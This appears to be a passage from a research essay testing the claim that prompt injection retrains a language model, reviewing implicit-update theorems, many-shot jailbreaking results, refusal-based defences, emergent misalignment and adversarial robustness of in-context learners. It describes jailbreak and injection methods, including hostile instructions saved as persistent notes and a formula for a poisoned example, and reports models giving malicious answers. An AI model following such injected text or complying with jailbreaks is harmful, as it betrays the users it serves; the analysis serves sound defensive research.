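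A second experiment tested whether the implicit changes resemble training, using a single-layer model that had learned to solve regression problems from examples in its context. Dherin and colleagues calculated the implicit update as the number of examples grew. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The two procedures reduced the error on new inputs in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions, so the implicit update does look like learning in this setting. But the model had trained only on such problems, and von Oswald and colleagues had already found a close match with gradient descent under similar conditions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a similar match when a language model reads a command in an email.

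Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the theorem to current language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Because Gemma, Google's family of open models, has no bias vectors to hold the second correction, they put it into scaling factors at the end of the block. They applied rank-1 updates to the two matrices at the start of the MLP. They also proved versions for the designs used in Llama, Mistral, Falcon and other models.

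Goldwaser and colleagues ran their main test on Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model wrote the forecast with the prompt in its input. The patched model received neither the prompt nor the words already written, so the researchers calculated new weights for every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent, but a more stable version of the update restored it to 100 per cent. The method also worked with images on a larger Gemma model and with text on Falcon 7B.

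The algorithm calculates the update only after the model has processed the prompt, which matters for the retraining argument. It first runs the original model on the full prompt and records every layer's output, then works out which weights would reproduce those outputs. The update therefore describes what the prompt did, and the model never calculates it when it processes a prompt normally. Dherin and colleagues likewise call their updates implicit because no hardware performs them. Goldwaser and colleagues add that the equivalence does not show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

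### Why the equivalence is so general

The theorem relies on the fact from linear algebra that, for any non-zero vector and any target vector, some matrix turns the first into the second. The same is true of single numbers. Suppose a device doubles its input, and something in its surroundings raises the input from 1 to 4, so the output rises from 2 to 8. We can describe this as a device that still doubles but has an input of 4, or as a device with an input of 1 whose multiplier has risen from 2 to 8. Both descriptions give the right output, but the second gives no reason to think the device has learned something.

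The result therefore holds for every kind of prompt, and even for a network with random weights that has never been trained and cannot do any task. It also holds if attention is replaced with a recurrent layer or a state-space layer, two other ways of carrying information along a sequence. In one comparison by Dherin and colleagues, the changes to the implicit weights shrank with each new token in an attention model but never settled down in a recurrent model. But because context acts like a change of weights in all these designs, that fact cannot explain a weakness peculiar to transformers. Attack tests are needed to find out whether other designs are easier or harder to hijack.

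The equation also has more than one solution. In the worked example, one could add any numbers to the second column of ΔW and still turn (1, 0) into (1, 2). Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would reproduce a model's output. In principle, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the entire context, though in practice this caused numerical problems. They prefer small rank-1 changes spread over the layers because these are easier to interpret. If a prompt really retrained the model, it would have changed particular weights, but here the analyst chooses which weights to treat as changed.

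Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of updates as gradient descent, with one step for each token of the context. This looks like a proof of premise 1, but they explain in a remark that the form follows from algebra. Let G_i be the change in the weights when the next token joins the context. Then, for any G_i whatever,

$$W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=-\frac{1}{h}\,\text{trace}(G_i^{T}W)$$

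The trace here multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. Each loss L_i is built from the step it is supposed to explain, and every token brings a new loss. Each loss is also linear, so it has no minimum for the model to converge to. The exception is linear attention with suitably chosen weights and labelled examples, where the formula reduces to one ordinary step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in von Oswald's construction.

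The formula bears on premise 4, the claim that no trained safeguard survives, mainly because it contains the trained weights. Training sets both W and the attention weights that determine δA, so a hostile text does not determine the update by itself. If attention gives the text no weight at some token, δA and the update are both zero there. Training could in principle produce a model in which commands from an untrusted source have no effect.

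An email assistant can't ignore the email, since the customer wants a summary of it. The developer needs an update that changes the content of the summary without making a call to the email tool more likely. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it.

Goldwaser and colleagues proved that rewriting a prompt exactly as a change of weights can fail if a block normalises the MLP's output and has no adjustable scaling factors after that step. They know of no real model built like this. Such a model would still read its context and act on it, so there is no reason to think it would be safe from prompt injection.

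### How long the change lasts and which queries it affects

The theorem confirms premise 3 on its weak reading, that some set of retrained weights would have given the same answer. The strong reading, that placing text in the context is equivalent to fine-tuning, fails first because fine-tuning makes lasting changes, while the exact weights given by an implicit update differ for every token, even within one answer. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that reusing one token's update while the model writes freely goes wrong, since each new token brings its own attention values.

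The 2×2 example shows how the update depends on the query. If a second token has A(x′) = (1, 1) and attention at this token ignores the context, the correct output is still (1, 1), so the correct update is zero. The update calculated for the first token would give (1, 3). By contrast, fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, which is why fine-tuning on one task can damage behaviour on another.

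Dherin and colleagues look for a single weight change that works for many queries, which they call a static "thought patch". They calculate the exact update for each query in a sample, then find the one matrix that comes closest to all these updates. In a one-layer regression model, patches based on more queries (up to 100) worked better on queries outside the sample.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues developed this into a method for language models in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025). They run Gemma 3 on a set of completed tasks with and without an instruction in the prompt. At each layer, they fit and store a change of weights that reproduces the average difference between the two runs. The table gives the one-billion-parameter model's success rates on new examples, measured by similarity in meaning for translation and by accuracy for the other tasks.

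| Task | Instruction or data in the prompt | Patched weights, nothing in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a word from French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a word from Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name the capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |
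| The same look-up, with the question reworded | Not reported | 42.7% |

The patch worked well for simple standing instructions. Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic. A patch for rewriting offensive sentences cut the share that remained toxic from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent. The instruction itself cut it to 6.7 per cent and preserved the meaning better. Patches worked much less well for facts. Even with only four entries in the dictionary, rewording the question reduced accuracy from 100 to 83.3 per cent, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the form of the questions.

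Applying a thought patch is retraining, because it changes the stored weights. A prompt does not change them by itself, which is why the method needs a sample of queries and a fitting step. The method also requires write access to the weights, which a stranger who sends an email does not have.

An injection can still outlast its conversation without changing the weights. Some assistants save notes about a customer, and the surrounding program puts these notes into later contexts. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to save a hostile instruction as a note, the model will read that instruction in every conversation that loads the note, even after the customer deletes the email. The weights are unchanged, although the customer may see behavior much like that of a retrained model. Customers whose assistants do not load the note are unaffected. Deleting the note removes the instruction,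 whereas repairing a fine-tuned model means restoring or retraining its weights. A developer can also restrict what the assistant may save or ask the customer to approve each note.

### The same text in the prompt and in training

If reading a text were equivalent to training on it, a model should be able to do the same things after either. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it invented facts, either in its context or as fine-tuning data, and asked questions that required some inference.

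One set of facts described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, as in "[name] directed [film]." The test gave a description and four names to choose from. The model was almost always right when the whole data set was in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to choose names that had come second in other training sentences, regardless of the question.

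Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in the other tests. It still worked better on comparisons between nonsense creatures, where the model had to reverse statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and clearly better on syllogisms. In a larger test, which used 110 categories of animals and objects with invented names, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts in the data. When the data contained only one fact about a category, putting it in the prompt helped very little. For the largest sets, the prompt also included only an eighth of the documents, because long contexts caused interference.

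Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts while they were in its context, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the enlarged data often did as well as models that read the original facts in context, and sometimes better. The gap between reading and training therefore lies in what a model takes from a given text, not in a fixed limit on what weights can store. Premise 3 requires that gap to be negligible.

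The result is not entirely reassuring for security, because text in the context may influence a model more during one conversation than the same text would as training data. Plain fine-tuning took between 200 and 1,000 steps and left the model able to use the facts only narrowly. But a model that reads a false claim in an email can immediately combine it with the customer's request and the other messages.

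### What a prompt can make a model do

The remaining comparison is between the behaviours that each method can reach. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that prompts have a limit that fine-tuning does not. Suppose a token divides its attention between two words of a request, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Now put a prompt in front that draws half of the attention. The two words then keep 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. If t is the attention output without the prompt, α is the prompt's share of attention and p is the average value it contributes, the new output is

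$$t'=(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\,p$$

The prompt can shift the output towards p and dilute the rest, but it can't change how the token divides its attention among the parts of the request. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the queries and keys. The limit on prompts is exact for one attention layer. In deeper layers, the prompt has already had some influence on the vectors for the request, so the ratios of attention between the request's parts can change.

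Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine skills from pretraining, but cannot teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. Fine-tuning could teach such a task even with no more adjustable parameters than the prompt had. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from the Bayesian account of in-context learning in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. If a prompt only shifts the odds among things the model learned in pretraining, some target tasks will be out of reach for any prompt, and only changing the weights can add them.

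Several theorems seem to contradict this. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) examines whether a prompt can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the paper shows that added vectors can make a transformer with fixed weights imitate any continuous function, and that a single attention head is enough. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even one layer of softmax attention with random, untrained weights can be prompted to approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. The prompt determines nearly all of the layer's behaviour by making it estimate each output as a weighted average, as a standard statistical method does.

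These prompts are soft prompts or prefixes, lists of numbers that need not correspond to any word. A developer can feed them directly into the network, but someone who writes an email can only supply tokens. Soft prompts can produce many more behaviors than text prompts of the same length. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible rules for answering a one-token question, and a one-token prompt can select at most three of them. A single soft vector can select any of the 27 in a transformer designed for the purpose. In LLaMA-7B, trying all 32,000 tokens as one-token prompts gave 24,426 different continuations, while Petrov and colleagues found at least 46,812 by varying one soft vector.

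Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, made of real tokens. The prompt is a program in a simple machine language, and the transformer carries it out step by step, writing down each step. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

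Qiu and colleagues designed the weights of this transformer to run programs, so their theorem does not imply that a model trained on ordinary text can be prompted to do anything. Their transformer is also a small counterexample to the idea that a transformer must confuse instructions with data. The program comes first, the encoded input follows, and the output is correct for every possible input. No input can replace the program unless the program was written to follow instructions in its input. The encoding has much the same role as a parameterised query in a database, and an assistant that reads emails in plain language has no such encoding.

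In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several limits on what text prompts can do. No transformer with fixed weights can solve every task using prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. They explain that this is consistent with the universality theorems, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on average, because its influence fades as the answer goes on. If the prompt is far too long, the model gives practically the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

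Yu and colleagues contrast this with training, where more data generally helps. The contrast holds only for prompts above some length, which the theorem does not specify. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which performance kept improving with hundreds or thousands of examples in the context.

These limits do not protect the email assistant. A call to the email tool is short, so the effect of a short injection has little time to fade. An attacker may also want a prompt that swamps the question, even though a developer who wants useful answers would consider it a failure. Yu and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one desired answer. This means that no known efficient method works in every case, but an attacker needs only one case to work.

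The strong reading of premise 3 therefore fails, but most attackers don't need it to be true. The assistant can already search messages and forward a file, because its developers trained it to do both on request, so the stranger doesn't need to teach it a new skill. The attack only has to trigger those skills at the wrong moment, which is well within what Petrov and colleagues show a prompt can do.

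## Whether many harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful fine-tuning

The retraining analogy is most plausible for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the context with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and then asks another harmful question. Fine-tuning a model on the same examples would also make it more likely to comply, so researchers can test whether prompting and fine-tuning have the same effect.

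### How success grows with the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts containing many harmful examples on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The tests asked for dangerous help, posed yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, or tried to make the model insult the user. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make every model give malign answers.

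A success rate reveals little while an attack is still failing, so the team also measured the probability that a model assigned to a harmful answer. The average negative logarithm of this probability followed a power law in the number of examples n:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\right]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

If K is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C sets the height of the line (its intercept), and α sets its slope, which is how fast the model learns from the examples. With made-up values of C = 8 and α = 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.03 per cent after one example, 14 per cent after 16 and 37 per cent after 64. If safety training doubles C, the attacker can still reach 37 per cent by using 256 examples instead of 64.

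Harmless tasks such as trivia questions also followed power laws, which suggests that the attack exploits the ordinary ability to learn from examples. The law doesn't show how that ability works. Anil and colleagues note that it resembles the power laws for pretraining and fine-tuning, but they also derive similar laws from two simple models of induction heads, the attention heads that find and copy earlier patterns.

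### Whether training can change the slope

Anil and colleagues measured the line during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. They then trained models on the attack itself, rewarding harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and the slope still hardly changed. If all training left the slope about the same, a long enough prompt would always overcome the safeguard, and premise 4 of the retraining argument (no trained safeguard survives) would hold for this attack.

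Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, a mix of ordinary ones and attacks that ended in a proper response. For attacks that elicit insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. For one of three sets of harmful questions, the slope became flatter but stayed negative. From that slope, they estimate that about 256 examples would jailbreak the model, roughly four times as many as its context could hold. Fine-tuning almost eliminated jailbreaks from prompts with 48 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn harmless tasks from examples.

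The length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as those in their tests, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on short attacks and tested on attacks up to three times as long. One small model and 48 examples are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result counts against premise 4 because training changed how fast the model picked up harmful behaviour from its prompt.

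Newer models are still somewhat vulnerable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent on DeepSeek-V3. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, from September 2026, reports much higher success rates. Twelve text examples raised the rate from 10.8 to 46.9 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 19.3 to 50.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 3.5. Those attacks also used adversarial alterations of the text, so the examples may not account for the whole increase.

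### The claim that the examples train the model

Chen and colleagues make the most direct case that harmful examples retrain the model. They first recorded the internal vector at the last token of a harmful question in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples placed before the question. They then projected the vectors onto the two directions that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the vectors lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models refuse. With 16, they lay among those of harmless prompts, and the vectors for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay in order between these two positions.

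This drift helps explain why refusal fails, since the model comes to represent the harmful question much as it represents a harmless one. But almost any account in which examples gradually change the answer would predict such a drift. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the models on the same examples and see whether the vectors move in the same direction. Chen and colleagues do not report that experiment and instead rely on a derivation.

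Write Z(x; θ) for the model's internal vectors on a question x with weights θ, L_i for the model's error on the i-th harmful example, and J for the matrix of rates at which the vectors change as the weights change. With g as the average gradient of the errors, the central step becomes

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i,\qquad Z^*(x;\theta):=Z(x;\ \theta-\eta g)\approx Z(x;\theta)-\eta\,J\,g$$

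The sign := means "is defined as", so Z* is defined as what the vectors would be after a gradient step on the harmful examples. The rest of the line correctly works out how far a small step would move them. But the argument also needs to show that a model with fixed weights produces roughly Z* when the examples are in its context. Chen and colleagues instead use Z* as their symbol for the vectors with the examples in context, which assumes the equivalence they set out to prove.

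They also cite the implicit weight update of Dherin and colleagues. That update exists for any text and any weights, and its formula doesn't measure the model's error on the harmful answers, so it cannot show that harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful fine-tuning.

The formula also fits the measured drift poorly. It averages over the N examples, so 16 similar examples should move the vectors about as far as one does, but the vectors kept moving as examples were added. One could let the step size η grow with N, but that would assume the result instead of deriving it.

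### A refusal placed after the question

Chen and colleagues' defence places its one example, a harmful question with a refusal, after the attacker's question. The opposing update is supposed to pull the question's vectors back towards refusal:

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

In the open models tested, tokens do not attend to later ones, so nothing placed after the question can change the question's own vectors. The second term is therefore exactly zero at those tokens. The refusal can influence only what follows it, including the answer.

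The defence nevertheless works well. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, as scored by an automated classifier. In the escalation attack, a user leads the conversation towards harmful content over several turns.

| Model | Many-shot, undefended | Many-shot, defended | Escalation, undefended | Escalation, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
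| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the undefended rates are doubtful. For Qwen with 32 examples, the paper gives 39.5 per cent in one place and 22.0 per cent in another. The defended rates stayed low up to 256 examples, and ordinary performance barely changed (Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent). Chen and colleagues leave a fuller test against adaptive attackers to future work.

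The effect of a refusal depended strongly on its position. On Llama, the many-shot success rate was 58.0 per cent with a refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5 per cent with the same refusal among the harmful examples. Anil and colleagues had already found that refusals at the start reduced success only from 61 to 54 per cent. The formula cannot explain the effect of position, because the order of the examples does not change the sum in the derivation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal produces an unusually large gradient, but it should do so at the start of the prompt as well.

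A simpler explanation is that text just before the answer strongly influences it. This would also explain why the defence stops escalation attacks, which contain no set of harmful examples to cancel out. Anil and colleagues got a similar effect with plain warnings, which contain no question and answer for a model to train on. Placing warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate of their attack from 61 to 2 per cent.

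Chen and colleagues did not test a refusal placed between the last harmful example and the attacker's question, where it could change the question's vectors. If a refusal there worked no better than one placed after the question, those vectors would matter less than the researchers' account requires.

### Examples as evidence

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* applies the Bayesian account of in-context learning to the same attacks, with two modes of behaviour, safe and harmful. Safety training makes the harmful mode improbable but does not remove it. Each harmful example is then evidence that the harmful mode is the right one for this conversation. If λ is the initial probability of that mode and each of k examples contributes evidence a, then

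$$\Pr(\text{harmful mode}\mid k\text{ examples})=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+k\,a\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If λ is 1 per cent and each example triples the odds of the harmful mode, the probability of that mode is 45 per cent after four examples and over 98 per cent after eight. Examples of refusal count as evidence against the harmful mode.

In tests on seven models, attacks succeeded more often when the prompt had more harmful examples, when a larger share of its examples were harmful, and when the harmful examples covered more varied topics. With eight text examples on GPT-5.4, the success rate was 12.2 per cent when two were harmful and 35.7 per cent when all eight were. These trends agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because one would expect fine-tuning also to do more damage when there is more data, more of it is harmful and it is more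 varied.

The shape of the curve is a harder test. A success rate that starts low should accelerate before it levels off. On GPT-5.4, the first four text examples added 18 percentage points, the next four 7 and the last four 11, which does not look like the lower half of an S-shaped curve. The study also found that the internal vectors of one model fell into two clusters more naturally than into one, three or four. But the vectors came from prompts with different mixtures of examples, and a model that had only learned to imitate its prompt might also produce two clusters.

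Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more exact version, in which evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples. They combined examples with steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. In their formula, the log-odds of the behaviour after N examples, with steering of strength m, are

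$$\log\text{odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

where b is the log-odds at the start and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces that number to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an undesirable persona, such as a psychopathic one, then asked it yes-or-no questions. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it. Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97. The formula fits much more closely than a rising trend would, but it has four adjustable constants and describes averages over many prompts.

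Even a fit this close may not show which of the two accounts is right. Chen and colleagues believe that harmful examples push the internal vectors steadily in one direction. If they do, steering in that direction should also add to the examples' effect.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three others, including Anil's power law, on seven models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four fitted about equally well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Their formula is useful mainly because it separates a behaviour's initial probability from how readily examples bring it out. Instruction tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. This matches Anil's finding of a higher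 intercept and an unchanged slope.

Arora and colleagues suggest that safety training may be too brief, compared with pretraining, to do more than this. In small models they trained on artificial data, heavier fine-tuning did change what the models had learned about the unwanted behaviours. Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter slope fits that explanation.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Consistently wrong labels should distinguish the accounts, since only a gradient learner would be expected to adopt a false rule. Bigelow and colleagues used such labels in a task where "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had exchanged meanings. The model learned the new meanings from examples, which seems to favor the gradient account, and the results again followed the formula. But Bigelow and colleagues treat the exchanged labels as one more concept the model can come to believe in, and their theory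 is difficult to refute if it can add concepts so freely.

A more decisive test would put the harmful examples in the prompt of one copy of a model and fine-tune another copy on them. If reading the examples acts like training on them, both copies' internal vectors should shift in the same direction, and both copies should give harmful answers to the same unrelated questions. Research on emergent misalignment has begun to compare the answers to unrelated questions.

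### How far the harm spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow data. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Afonin and colleagues later reported that narrow examples in a prompt could cause broad misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared harmful fine-tuning with harmful prompting in four open models. For each model, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code, put eight examples of malicious answers in a second copy's prompt, and told a third copy to act evil in its system prompt. All the copies then answered ordinary user questions, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the original model's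 internal vectors for each question and those for the insecure code.

| Method | Average harmfulness | Correlation between distance and harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
| Eight malicious examples in the prompt | 17.46 | +0.429 |
| An instruction to act evil | 49.94 | −0.082 |

After fine-tuning, all four models showed the most harm on questions that resembled the training data, and less as the questions became less similar. With harmful examples in the prompt, two models showed a strong trend in the opposite direction, and the other two showed little or no trend. Prompting and fine-tuning evidently spread the harm in different ways here.

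However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the fine-tuned models had learned from insecure code, while the prompts contained malicious answers to general questions. Distance from insecure code is therefore an odd measure to apply to the prompted models. Putting the insecure code in the prompt would show whether the difference comes from the method or the data.

Anil and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow set of examples in a prompt has a narrow effect. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception. Examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. These results are hard to reconcile with Afonin's finding unless the outcome depends on the model or the kind of example.

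The effects of fine-tuning also appear harder to undo than those of harmful examples in a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model then seemed aligned on the standard test, but when they added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, it gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a single refusal in the right place overcame dozens of harmful examples in the prompt. The two studies measured different harms, so their numbers are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that reading harmful examples and training on them are different processes.

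### One instruction and no examples

Most prompt injections do not resemble many-shot jailbreaking. The stranger's email contained only a command and no examples, so the sum in Chen and colleagues' formula has no terms. Adding a few examples would not have helped the stranger much, since five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, and Ackerman and Panickssery found attacks with four generally ineffective.

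The many-shot results might also apply when an attacker puts many harmful examples into a long document that the assistant later retrieves. This would need testing, because the examples would appear inside a document rather than as earlier turns of the conversation. Chen and colleagues warn that attacks through tools may involve other mechanisms.

An ordinary injection relies on the model's training to follow instructions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, telling the models to act evil produced nearly three times as much harm as eight examples and almost twice as much as fine-tuning on insecure code. But that instruction was in the system prompt, where models learn to follow a developer's instructions. An injected instruction arrives in an email, for example, and the attack succeeds only if the model follows it there too.

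## Whether a system that learns from its context must be open to hijacking

Premise 4 of the retraining argument is that no trained safeguard survives hostile retraining. Nobody can prove much about a commercial language model, but researchers can test the premise on small transformers that learn regression or classification from examples. In the simplest of these, an attacker can control the answer completely with one false example. Larger ones are also vulnerable after ordinary training, but further training can make them much harder to hijack.

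### One false label

In the regression example, a layer of linear attention took one gradient step on (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η/N = 0.1, and predicted 3 for the new input 3. Now suppose an attacker can replace the label 4 with any number a. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = 0.1\times(1\times 2+2\times a)\times 3 = 0.6+0.6a$$

The attacker can therefore get any answer. To get −9, the attacker sets a = −16. If the label has to stay at 4, changing that example's input from 2 to −8 gives the same answer. Adding unaltered examples forces the attacker to use larger numbers, but the attacker can still get any answer however many are added.

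Taking more gradient steps makes the prediction worse. With a = −16, it moves from −9 after one step towards the least-squares answer, −18. Softmax attention doesn't help either. It averages the labels with weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, which gives about −15.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved the general result for a single layer of linear attention trained on regression problems. At any point in training, an attacker who replaces one example can make the layer give any chosen answer. If the attacker wants the answer y_bad and uses an ordinary-looking input x_adv, the label to attach is

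$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^{T}W x_q}{x_{\text{adv}}^{T}W x_q}$$

where M is the number of examples, x_q is the new input and W is a matrix that the layer learned in training. In the example above, M is 2 and W is 0.2, and the formula gives −16.

The attacker has to know the new input and the other examples to use the formula. A stranger who sends an email usually doesn't know what the customer will ask, but can still do harm. The label −16 changes the implied weight to −3, so the layer gives a negative answer for every positive input.

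Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the learning rule, which adds up the examples without checking whether one is inconsistent with the rest. More training can't fix this in a single linear layer, except by teaching it to ignore its examples, so premise 4 is true of this one design. If training halved the step size, the prediction would be 0.3 + 0.3a, and the attacker would use −31 instead. Without an attack, the prediction would drop from 3 to 1.5, further from the right answer of 6.

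### Learning rules that limit the damage

Statisticians have worked on corrupted data since the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source and the rest comes from the distribution being studied. The goal is to find a method whose error stays small whatever the corrupted part contains.

Suppose the prompt also includes the correct example (3, 6). The three examples now imply weights of 2, −8 and 2. A learner that takes the median gets 2 and correctly predicts 6, whatever label the attacker chose. Gradient descent can be equally robust if it uses the median of the examples' gradients at each step. In this example, the weight then settles at 2 for any false label. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients, so one extreme gradient can outweigh all the others.

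*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) tested a more general method of this kind on regression data, a tenth of which was corrupt. The error was close to 0.1, about the best that any method could achieve. So even if language models did learn from their prompts by gradient descent, it would not follow that a hostile prompt could make them do anything an attacker wanted.

Some robust methods handle only certain kinds of corruption. *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) studies learners that minimise absolute rather than squared errors when an attacker can change labels but not inputs. In the three-example problem, such a learner withstands (2, −16) but fails against (10, −80), because an example with a large input counts for more. The median gradient withstands both.

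If the honest data are noisy, no method can remove the attacker's influence entirely, because false examples can pass for ordinary variation. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that when an attacker controls a share η of the data and the noise has variance σ², every algorithm has a squared error of at least a constant times η²σ². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives the matching figure for normally distributed data, an error (before squaring) proportional to ση.

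These limits apply only while most of the data are genuine. If the only examples are (1, 2) and (2, −16), nothing in the data shows which is false. An attacker will have some influence over any system that learns from its context, in proportion to the attacker's share of the evidence, and can gain complete control if that share reaches half. Unlimited influence from a single example is a fault of the particular learning rule.

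### Whether transformers can learn a robust rule

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression problems, each with 40 examples of 20 numbers. They attacked a model by using its gradients to adjust some of the examples until its answer approached a target. After ordinary training, an eight-layer model could be hijacked by changing the input of just one example, though attacks that changed only labels usually had to change several.

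*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reported that a trained transformer handled outliers in its prompt better than standard methods did. But those outliers were random, and a model may tolerate random errors much better than errors chosen to mislead it.

Adding layers did not consistently help in Anwar's tests. Longer prompts helped when the attacker controlled a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference when the attacker controlled a fixed share of them. Robust statistics would predict this.

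The researchers then tried adversarial training, attacking the model throughout training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Models trained against three false examples also resisted attacks with seven. Adding 100,000 steps of this training to a finished model worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against false labels and very little after training against false inputs. Protection against one kind of attack carried over only partly to the other.

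This result counts strongly against premise 4. The safeguard was in the trained weights, and it mostly held against hostile examples in the context. The attacks were also computed against the adversarially trained models themselves, rather than transferred from other models. But the evidence is experimental, and a longer search might find attacks that work.

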